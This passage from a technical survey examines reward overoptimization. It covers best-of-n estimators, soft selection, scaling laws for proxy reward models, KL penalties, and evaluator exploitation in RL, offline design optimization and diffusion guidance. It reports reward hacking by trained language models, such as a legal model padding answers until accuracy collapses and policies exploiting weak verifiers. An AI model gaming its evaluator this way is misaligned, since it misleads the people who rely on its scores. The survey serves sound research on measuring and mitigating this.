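Measuring the reference score separately at each n wastes answers. A single estimate at n = 1,000 takes 1,000 answers per prompt, and an estimate at n = 100 takes another 100. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found a way to reuse the answers while developing WebGPT, a language model that browses the web to answer questions.

They draw one pool of N answers and average the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of size n. They don't need to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy score, from $S_1$ at the bottom to $S_N$ at the top. Answer $S_i$ wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. If $R(S_i)$ is the reference score of that answer, the estimate is

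$$\hat{J}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R(S_i).$$

This estimate is unbiased for every n up to N.

For example, a pool of four answers might have reference scores of 0, 4, 8 and 2, ordered from the lowest proxy score to the highest. Of the six possible pairs, the second answer has the higher proxy score in one, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the estimate for n = 2 is (4 + 2×8 + 3×2)/6, or 4.33. Repeating the calculation for n = 1, 3 and 4 gives the full curve.

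| n | Weights on the four answers | Estimated reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 |

The top answer has a weight of n/N, so when n equals N, the estimate for each prompt depends on a single answer. This makes the right-hand end of the curve, where a fall is most likely to appear, the noisiest part. Neighbouring points also share most of their answers, so the curve can look smooth and still be wrong. Using more prompts helps, as does a pool several times larger than the largest n of interest.

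Nakano and colleagues used the estimator to predict human preferences. One reward model selected the answers, and another, trained on separate data, scored them. The predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too optimistic at larger n, because the search would eventually exploit the second model as well.

### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n can increase pressure only one draw at a time, and the first steps are large. Going from one draw to two already raises the winner's average rank from 0.50 to 0.67. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues introduced a continuous version in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). It draws n answers as before but then chooses among them at random, picking answer i with probability

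$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta \hat{r}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta \hat{r}_j}},$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is the answer's proxy score. At $\beta = 0$ every answer is equally likely, which is the same as sampling from the base policy. As $\beta$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With three answers that score 0, 1 and 2, the top one has a probability of 33% at $\beta = 0$, 67% at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$. (Notation varies. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, but Khalaf and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\beta$ itself, so a small $\lambda$ means strong pressure in one paper and weak pressure in the other.)

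As the pool grows with $\beta$ fixed, the outputs approach a *tilted* distribution, in which each output's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta \hat{r}(y)}$. No other distribution achieves a higher proxy score for the same KL divergence from the base policy. For proxy scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the output distribution with a pool of n answers is within $\sinh^2(\beta/2)/n$ nats of the tilted one. With 1,000 answers, this bound is about 0.04 nats at $\beta = 5$ but 5.5 nats at $\beta = 10$, so a pool of fixed size is guaranteed to stay close to the tilted distribution only up to a certain pressure.

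Tilting also makes it easy to see where a turning point comes from. If $r$ is the reference score of an output, then under the tilted policy $\pi_\beta$

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r, \hat{r}).$$

The reference score rises as long as proxy and reference scores are positively correlated among the answers that the search currently returns, and starts to fall when that correlation becomes negative. A correlation measured on the base policy's answers predicts only the initial change in the reference score. Khalaf and colleagues use this condition, with ranks in place of raw scores, to find the best $\beta$ from a sample of answers with both scores.

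The researchers compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n on a proxy they had deliberately broken. The language model Pythia-1.4B generated 60,000 answers to one prompt. The researchers set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where they reversed the relationship so that a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As the number of draws, n, increased, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\beta$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

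The same pattern appeared with proxies that had not been deliberately corrupted. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM, a reward model that also served as the true reward. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where the true reward rose and then fell under best-of-n, soft best-of-n reached the peak and avoided the decline.

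Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) also found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that softer selection helps most when the proxy is poor. But they count any nonzero error in the proxy as overoptimization, a much looser standard than a falling reference score.

Soft selection, which all of these papers present as a remedy, is more useful in an experiment on amplification as a second way to vary pressure on the same pool. If the reference score falls both when $n$ rises and when $\beta$ rises, the fall is unlikely to be an artifact of always picking the highest-scoring sample.

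### The curve that Gao and colleagues predicted

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect of best-of-n on a trained evaluator in this much detail. Their gold model was the reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. In each comparison used to train the proxies, they marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, with no random errors. (They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than guessing.)

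As n increased, the average gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, a simple formula fitted the gain over the base policy:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of $d$, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in soft best-of-n) controls how quickly the gain wears away. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is its position.)

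Small changes in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way when we count in draws, as with the formula from Yano and colleagues. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. If $\beta$ is 0.15 instead, the peak moves to 11.1 nats, or about 180,000 draws.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted their results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, since they could not have adjusted the formula to fit data they had not yet collected. But the formula also predicts an unlimited loss at extreme pressure, and 10 nats is far too little to test that.

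Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. The gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, and the fall depended on the quality of the evaluator. Selecting on the gold model could not have produced that fall. These results closely match the amplification signature, and they come from an evaluator's own mistakes rather than errors the researchers designed.

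Gao and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ reflects how much of the selection acts on noise, and $\beta$ reflects the proxy's failures on unusual answers. This is plausible, but they did not measure the two effects separately. They also needed a different formula for their reinforcement learning runs.

They also varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow trends as clean as those for proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Repetition didn't help: going through 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, but 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. (Pure guessing gives 0.693.)

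### Varying the data as well as the pressure

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and focused on the amount of data.

| | Gao and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold model | 6 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Base policy | GPT-3, 1.2 billion parameters | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 4 billion parameters |
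| Proxies | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters |
| Comparisons | 100,000, with smaller sets in some runs | 600 to 300,000 |
| Largest n | 60,000 (about 10 nats) | 8,192 (about 8 nats) |

They tested every proxy on the same 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, using the estimator from Nakano and colleagues.

Varying n alone can't show why the reference score stopped rising. The generator may not have produced any better answers, or the proxy may have failed to select them. Varying the amount of data used to train the proxy can separate these explanations, because if a proxy trained on more data selects better answers from the same pool, the pool already contained them. This also changes the proxy's error without changing the generator, so it can test whether a fall in the reference score depends on that error.

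For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold score at any n they tried. This peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a fit of this form explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes. The pattern held for the larger proxies and for tilting instead of best-of-n. It also held, with slightly looser fits, when about a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model.

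Returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly. In the fit, going from 600 comparisons to 4,800 raises the peak more than going from 38,400 to 300,000.

The square root in the formula is less certain. Over this range of data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are almost linearly related, and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with error-free labels but not for the smallest one. They clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

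The square root comes from a theoretical model in which the quality of each answer is an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy can move at most K nats from the base policy, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K limits how far the search can go, and the number of comparisons, M, limits what the evaluator can learn. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, where p is the fraction that are relevant. The number of relevant answers limits how far above average the best of them is expected to be, if they are treated as draws from a normal distribution.

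In this model, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models generalize to new answers, and Aouad and colleagues tested theirs only on new prompts. The gold scores they examined were not normally distributed either. The results therefore support the formula better than the explanation behind it.

Their data sweep varied the number of prompts and training updates along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons and the proxies saw the data only once, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. The weaker proxies may have suffered from a lack of variety or a lack of training. The repetition test by Gao and colleagues suggests that training steps alone made little difference in their setup,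 but nobody has checked this for the newer models.

The peak gain is also a generous measure, because it is the gain from stopping at exactly the right n, and finding that n requires gold scores.

After its peak, the gold score may fall or only level off. Gao and colleagues observed a fall. Aouad and colleagues write that performance can "plateau or degrade", and their scaling results concern only the height of the peak. They plot full curves for some of the smallest proxies but don't report the size of any drop or a confidence interval for it. If a proxy's best n was the largest one tested, its curve has no turning point within the tested range.

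Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts that results level off as the budget grows. Its proxy scores each answer by the average quality that the comparisons imply, so any policy's average proxy score equals its average true reward, and a larger budget can't make the result worse. They warn that letting K grow faster than $\log(pM)$ risks overoptimization, but with a proxy like this one, the result would only stop improving.

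The experiment is therefore good evidence that more preference data lets selection achieve more, but much weaker evidence that harder selection does damage. Measuring the drop from the peak to a fixed larger n for each dataset size would test for damage using the existing scores. That n would have to be well below 8,192, because at 8,192 the estimate depends on only one answer for each of the 128 prompts.

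## Training steps, and comparing pressure across methods

In reinforcement learning, a policy writes answers, a frozen reward model scores them, and an update makes the answers that scored above average more likely. The updated policy then writes the next answers. Researchers save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, during training, and each one can serve as a pressure setting.

The evaluator stays the same at every checkpoint, but the policy's weights change, and its skill at the task may change too. Training can also gradually reach a trick that is too rare for best-of-n to find, if partial versions of the trick already score a little above average. Wahi notes that the base policy could in principle have produced such a trick, since a language model normally gives every allowed sequence of words some probability.

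### The reinforcement learning curve

Gao and colleagues ran this version of the experiment with the same gold model as in their best-of-n runs. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The gold score again rose and then fell, but a different formula fitted it. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

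The reinforcement learning formula has $\beta \log d$ where the best-of-n formula has $\beta d$. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the height is $\beta d$. It then declines more gently than the best-of-n curve, returning to its starting score at about 7.4 ($e^2$) times the KL of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n.

Small changes in $\beta$ move the peak a long way. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at about 20 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves it to about 106 nats. In their actual runs, Gao and colleagues could use one value of $\alpha$ for proxies of every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy appeared only in $\beta$.

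The formula cannot be right near $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removes that flaw but gave worse predictions at high KL. The evidence for this formula is also weaker than the evidence for the best-of-n formula, which correctly predicted results before anyone had collected them.

Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling a run's length roughly quadrupled the divergence. We would expect this if successive updates push in a consistent direction, because for small changes KL is proportional to the square of the distance moved. In best-of-n, when the number of draws is already large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats to the divergence.

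### Whether a KL penalty only stops training early

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. In theory, training to completion would produce the tilted distribution described earlier, and the penalty weight would set the pressure exactly. Aouad and colleagues call tilting an idealized form of this training and leave tests with real policy training to future work.

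Gao and colleagues tried several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how much KL the policy had used. A penalized run followed the same curve as an unpenalized one but settled partway along it, which they likened to early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, which fits the theory, since tilting gives the highest possible proxy score for any KL. But the gold score was no higher, so all of the extra proxy score was overrating. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

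Later evidence is mixed but suggests that the result does not hold in general. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models on general instructions and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. With a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 27.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% without one. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.8% and 44.2%. These gains should have been small if a penalty were just another way to stop early. Tuning the penalty weight gave the penalized runs more chances to do well by luck, but they also did better at the third size tested.

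Their experiments on grade-school maths problems are easier to reconcile with early stopping. When a small language model judged the answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, a penalty lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. Like the penalty, early stopping would help when the evaluator is easy to exploit and lose progress when it isn't.

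Other results show that the gold score depends on more than KL. Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the penalty so that it measured divergence from a recent policy instead of the original one. When they plotted gold scores against KL from the original policy on a summarization task, this method beat every weight of the ordinary penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's training data should make its predictions valid. The method avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances than those where penalized runs failed.

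The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contradicts Gao and colleagues, stating that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. By contrast, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that weakening a similar constraint fiftyfold raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Early stopping would explain this increase if the strongly constrained runs halted while the curve was still rising.

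### Steps, compute, KL or proxy score

To compare training with best-of-n, researchers need a number that stands for pressure in both.

| Measure | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Draws or training steps | An exact count | No exchange rate between the two |
| Compute | One unit for every method | Counts cost, even when the cost adds no selection |
| KL divergence | Measures the change in outputs | Includes changes that don't affect the score |
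| Proxy score | Measures what the search maximizes | Depends on the evaluator |

Training steps are hard to compare even between two training runs. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter policy had moved a shorter KL distance from its starting point than a 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

Compute can be just as misleading, because two runs with the same judge and similar compute per step can end very differently. Ackermann and colleagues propose *gradient regularization*, which steers training away from policies whose score changes sharply when their weights change slightly. In one set of runs, it added about 0.09 seconds to steps that took about 7.5 seconds, most of which went to generating answers. On the maths problems with a language model as judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8% accuracy with gradient regularization and 1.9%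 with ordinary training.

Two methods can apply different amounts of pressure at the same KL, though KL seems a more natural measure. Suppose the proxy scores of the base policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. By the argument that Aouad and colleagues use for true quality, no policy within K nats of the base policy can raise the average proxy score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-100 is about 3.6 nats from the base policy, so its limit is $2.69\sigma$, and it achieves $2.51\sigma$. Best-of-n therefore raises the proxy score almost as much as any method could at the same KL.

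Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Six nats of KL is strong optimization for best-of-n but may be quite mild for PPO. A researcher who compared the two methods at equal KL could therefore wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning resists overoptimization.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. This comparison leaves out changes that don't affect the proxy score, and overoptimization appears as a downward slope. Some difference remained, as reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but peaked at a higher gold score.

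The proxy score is also an imperfect measure of optimization pressure. Runs with different KL penalties lie on one curve when their gold scores are plotted against KL, but on separate curves when plotted against the proxy score, because the penalty raises the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score. Scores from different evaluators may also be on different scales.

Two policies can have the same KL divergence from the base policy and the same proxy score but still differ in quality. Suppose 10% of a base policy's answers are insightful, 10% are padded and 80% are plain. The proxy score is 1 for insightful and padded answers and 0 for plain ones. The reference score is the same except that padded answers get −1. Raising either the insightful or the padded share to 40%, at the expense of plain answers, moves the policy 0.32 nats from the base and raises the proxy score from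 0.2 to 0.5. The reference score rises from 0 to 0.3 if the insightful share increases, but falls to −0.3 if the padded share does.

### Why distance cannot rank methods

A method that can move a policy further may be less vulnerable to an evaluator's errors. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs. All three are worthless, but the evaluator gives the second one a score of 1. A long-range method can change their probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a move of 0.280 nats. A short-range method can only change them to about 33%, 40% and 27%, a move of 0.013 nats, but this makes the wrongly scored output more likely, while the long-range method makes it less likely.

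The long-range method can only move probability away from the overrated output, so the gap between proxy and true reward never exceeds its starting value of 1/3. The short-range method can reach a gap of 0.4 by moving less than a twentieth as far.

The example shows what the methods could produce, but a search for high proxy scores would never make the long-range move, because that move lowers the proxy score. True reward can't fall in the example either, since it is always zero. The example is still enough to refute a ranking by distance alone. Distance limits how much the gap can grow, through the bound given earlier, but the gap's actual size depends on whether the method moves towards the evaluator's errors.

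One method can justifiably be ranked above another when it can produce every policy the other can, because its largest possible gap is then at least as large. But Wahi points out that a search through the larger set of policies may not find the worst ones.

Comparisons also depend on where each experiment stops. In Wahi's five-output example with the rare error, true reward peaks at almost the same value under tilting as under best-of-n. At the highest pressure tested, it has fallen to 0.40 under tilting and is approaching 0.10 under best-of-n. With enough pressure, tilting would approach 0.10 too, so this difference doesn't make it safer.

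### Three checkpoints of a legal model

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of citations, legal terms and words in each answer, and gave no credit for correctness. They measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints.

| Step (of 476) | Logged KL | Proxy score | Correct answers |
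|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 42 of 84 (0.50) |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 37 of 84 (0.44) |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 28 of 84 (0.33) |

The proxy score rises while accuracy falls, which is the defining pattern of overoptimization. But three accuracy figures in random order would fall steadily one time in six. The drop from 42 to 37 is well within sampling error. The drop from 42 to 28 is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, and it comes from a single training run.

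A larger test, on 320 other questions, leaves little doubt that accuracy had fallen by the end of training, from 0.50 to 0.07. The drop may be due to missing answers. The model had to state its answer on the last line, but the software cut every response off at 256 tokens (word fragments). The reward for length pushed responses up to that limit, and the share with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or was cut off before it could give one.

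The logged KL values grew 7.8-fold between steps 15 and 45, close to the ninefold increase expected if KL grows with the square of the number of steps, although the middle value doesn't fit. If these values measured the divergence of whole answers, the bound given earlier would limit the change in average accuracy between those checkpoints to about 8 percentage points, but the measured drop was 17. Sampling error might explain the difference, or the logged value may be an average per token, as is common in training software. In that case, the divergence over a 140-token answer would be about 1 nat, and KL figures from different experiments may not be in the same unit.

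This sweep provides little evidence about how small reward errors grow, because a reward that ignores correctness has a large error from the start. Accuracy falls from the first checkpoint measured, so there is no turning point, and the sweep has no comparison run with a better reward.

### Longer sweeps with better comparisons

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the verifier's quality as well as the pressure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using another language model as the *verifier* to check each answer against a list of criteria. They did this with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of three more capable models applied the same criteria to the trained model's answers.

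With the weak verifier, the proxy score rose until the end of training or very near it, but the panel's score peaked earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. In the medical run, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. This is close to a direct measurement of amplification, because a growing part of each new gain was error. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

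The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at its last checkpoint. So the decline depended on the evaluator's error, as the amplification signature requires.

The study by Mahmoud and colleagues has two main weaknesses. They trained only one model per condition, and none on the panel's own scores. The criteria were also incomplete. On 78% of medical prompts, judges who didn't use the criteria preferred the original model's answers even to those of the model trained with the strong verifier.

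Raychev and colleagues tested story-writing policies every 10 training steps. The evaluators were language models trained to imitate a larger "gold" judge in picking the better of two stories. One 4-billion-parameter policy reached a gold rating of 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time.

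Some evaluators reasoned before choosing and others answered immediately. Those that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on ordinary stories, but their policies lost an average of 130 points between peak and final checkpoint, compared with 60 for the others. Accuracy on ordinary outputs was therefore a poor predictor of how well an evaluator held up under optimization pressure. The two groups were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

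## Gradient steps on inputs, and steering strength

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can only favour outputs that a policy has produced. If the frozen evaluator is a neural network, researchers can instead calculate which change to an input would raise the evaluator's score fastest, and make that change. They can also change a network's internal activations directly. Neither method alters any weights, so the network learns nothing new as optimization pressure rises. But both can put a network into states unlike any it encountered in training, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to its objective.

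### Following the evaluator's gradient

*Gradient ascent* on an input starts from a known design $x_0$ and repeats the update

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla_x \hat{f}(x_k),$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the frozen evaluator and $\eta$ is the step size. The number of steps $k$ sets the pressure, and the trusted reference scores the design after each step.

Suppose a design is a single number $x$, its true quality is $-(x-2)^2$ and the evaluator's score is $-(x-3)^2$. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent on the score reaches 2.02 after five steps, where true quality is close to its maximum of 0. Further steps move $x$ towards 3, and true quality falls towards −1.

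KL divergence cannot measure optimization pressure here, because a run from one starting point returns a single design, and the divergence of a single design from any continuous distribution of designs is infinite. Researchers have to report the number and size of the steps instead.

Engineers use this method when testing new designs is expensive. In *offline model-based optimization*, they train an evaluator on past designs and their measured scores, then search for a better design without further tests. Gradient ascent is still the most common way to search, according to *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026). The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) warns of "objective (or reward) hacking" when the search reaches designs unlike the training data.

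### Robot bodies, superconductors and DNA

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is the standard set of test problems. In one problem, 60 numbers describe the size, angle and position of a four-legged robot's limbs, and the goal is a body that runs fast. The researchers trained an evaluator on 25,009 bodies, took the 128 best, and adjusted each one with 200 gradient steps to raise the evaluator's score. A physics simulator then scored the results. The table gives these scores on the benchmark's normalized scale, averaged over eight runs.

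| Task | Trusted reference | Best starting design | Best of 128 after ascent | Median after ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot body (Ant) | Simulator | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| Second robot body (D'Kitty) | Simulator | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | Simulator | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 |
| Superconducting material | Learned model | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
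| Short DNA sequence that binds a protein | Measured values | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 |

On the Ant task, the best body after 200 steps scored only about half as high as the best one before the search. On the last two tasks, the method produced large gains. The "best of 128" column makes the results look better because it reports only the design that the reference scores highest. The median avoids this problem, but the table gives no median for the starting designs, so it can't be used to show a decline. The Ant result is therefore the only clear decline in the table.

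These figures describe only the end of each search. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, also plotted the true score after every step. With an ordinary evaluator, the designs did well at a hand-picked number of steps but soon got worse. They also trained a "conservative" evaluator by running gradient ascent from known designs and penalizing high scores on the inputs it reached. With this evaluator, the true score stayed high as the steps continued.

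This suggests that the fall came from the evaluator's errors, as do results from the Ant task. Optimizing the average score of five evaluators instead of the score of one raised the final best score from 0.293 to 0.445, and optimizing the lowest of the five scores raised it to 0.479. Both are still below the starting score of 0.565.

None of these comparisons includes a reference arm that follows the true objective. On the D'Kitty robot task, changing a single limb angle sharply reduced performance, so a search with steps that are too large could damage a design even if it followed the true objective. The simulator returns only a score, but researchers could estimate its gradient by changing each of the 60 numbers slightly, which would take 61 evaluations per step. If the true score fell even when the search followed this gradient, the step size would be a likely cause.

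*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more recent sweep, using DNA that controls gene activity in a human cell line. The researchers trained three evaluators, each on data that excluded sequences above a different cutoff: the 95th, 80th or 60th percentile of activity. At each gradient step, they scored the resulting sequences with a separate learned model. The evaluators' scores kept rising, but the separate model's scores improved substantially at first and then dropped in some conditions.

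The researchers expected gradient ascent to produce poor designs and were surprised by how well it did. The drops also followed no clear order. The drop appeared in the finished sequences with the 95th-percentile evaluator, but with the 60th-percentile one it appeared in the continuous blends of DNA letters that gradient ascent works on, which don't correspond to any real molecule. The reference can be wrong about such blends too, so this is weak evidence about the effect of evaluator error.

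### Why gradients find errors that sampling misses

Sampling finds an evaluator's errors slowly. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that if the errors average zero and have thin tails, the expected overrating of the best of N candidates is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the errors. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises this limit by only about 41%. Sampling is also unlikely to find very rare errors, such as a much rarer version of the trick described earlier. A million draws have at most about a 0.1% chance of selecting a one-in-a-billion error.

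Gradient steps can reach large errors without relying on chance. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's error is 0.01 times their sum. On random inputs, the values mostly cancel, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. But adding 0.1 to every value, which would be hard to notice in any one of them, raises the error by 10. Random sampling would need about $10^{23}$ draws to find an error that large. The evaluator's gradient includes this direction from the start because it combines the effects of all 10,000 values in one calculation.

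Gradient ascent also depends on the evaluator's slope, which can be wrong even when the scores are accurate. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. If the true slope is 1, the search will get stuck at a local maximum created by the error. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that bounds how badly such a search can perform in terms of the gap between the evaluator's gradient and the true one.

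Training data often leave much of an evaluator's slope undetermined, because working robots, stable molecules and natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. An evaluator trained on them learns how scores vary among valid inputs, but may learn little about how scores should change when an input stops being valid. Image reward models, for example, tend to be oversensitive to fine texture. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) shows that 30 steps of gradient ascent on one such model, PickScore, exploit this sensitivity by adding unnatural noise patterns instead of changing what the picture depicts.

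One precaution is to pass every candidate through a generator. *MIRA* (2025) examines a method in which the gradient changes only the random starting noise of a frozen image model, so the model still produces the final image. Even so, the search often finds oversaturated or unnatural images with high scores. A tiny change in noise can produce a very different image, so keeping the noise close to its starting point doesn't solve the problem, and the distance it moves is a poor measure of optimization pressure.

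### Raising the guidance scale

Image models of this kind, called *diffusion models*, start from random noise and turn it into an image over many small steps. *Guidance* adds a push towards a higher score at each step. The usual aim is to sample from the tilted distribution described earlier, with the *guidance scale* $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, write the guided motion as

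$$\dot{x}_t = b_t(x_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log h_t(x_t), \qquad h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\right].$$

The first term, $b_t$, is the model's ordinary motion from noise to image, and $\sigma_t$ sets how strong the push is at each time. The function $h_t$ is the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the finished images that the current noisy image might become, where $r$ is the frozen evaluator's score.

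$\lambda$ would be an ideal pressure setting if $h_t$ could be computed exactly, but that takes too much computation, so most software estimates $h_t$ from a few possible finished images, or just one. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this shortcut alone causes over-optimization. They study a normal distribution with a reward that is highest at one target point and falls with the square of the distance from it. If the variance is 1 and $\lambda = 2$, exact guidance moves the average sample 80% of the way to the target and leaves 20% of the variance. The one-sample shortcut moves it 128% of the way, past the target, and leaves only 1.8% of the variance. Using more samples reduces this over-optimization very slowly.

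The reward in this calculation contains no error, so a decline in image quality at high guidance scales doesn't show that the evaluator is flawed. The researchers found similar behaviour in FLUX.1, a large image model. When they rewarded brightness inside a circle and darkness outside it, ordinary guidance removed the welder specified in the prompt. After they corrected the guidance strength over time, the model achieved a high reward and kept the welder.

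Other reports of damage from guidance are hard to interpret for the same reason. *CoDe* (2025) shows images that match their text prompts poorly at guidance scales of 12 and 24, but either the evaluator or the guidance method could be responsible. A reference arm, guided towards the trusted reference at the same scale, would help separate these two causes.

### Steering activations

*Activation steering* applies the push inside a network. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activation*, which every layer updates. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of a fixed vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer:

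$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength.

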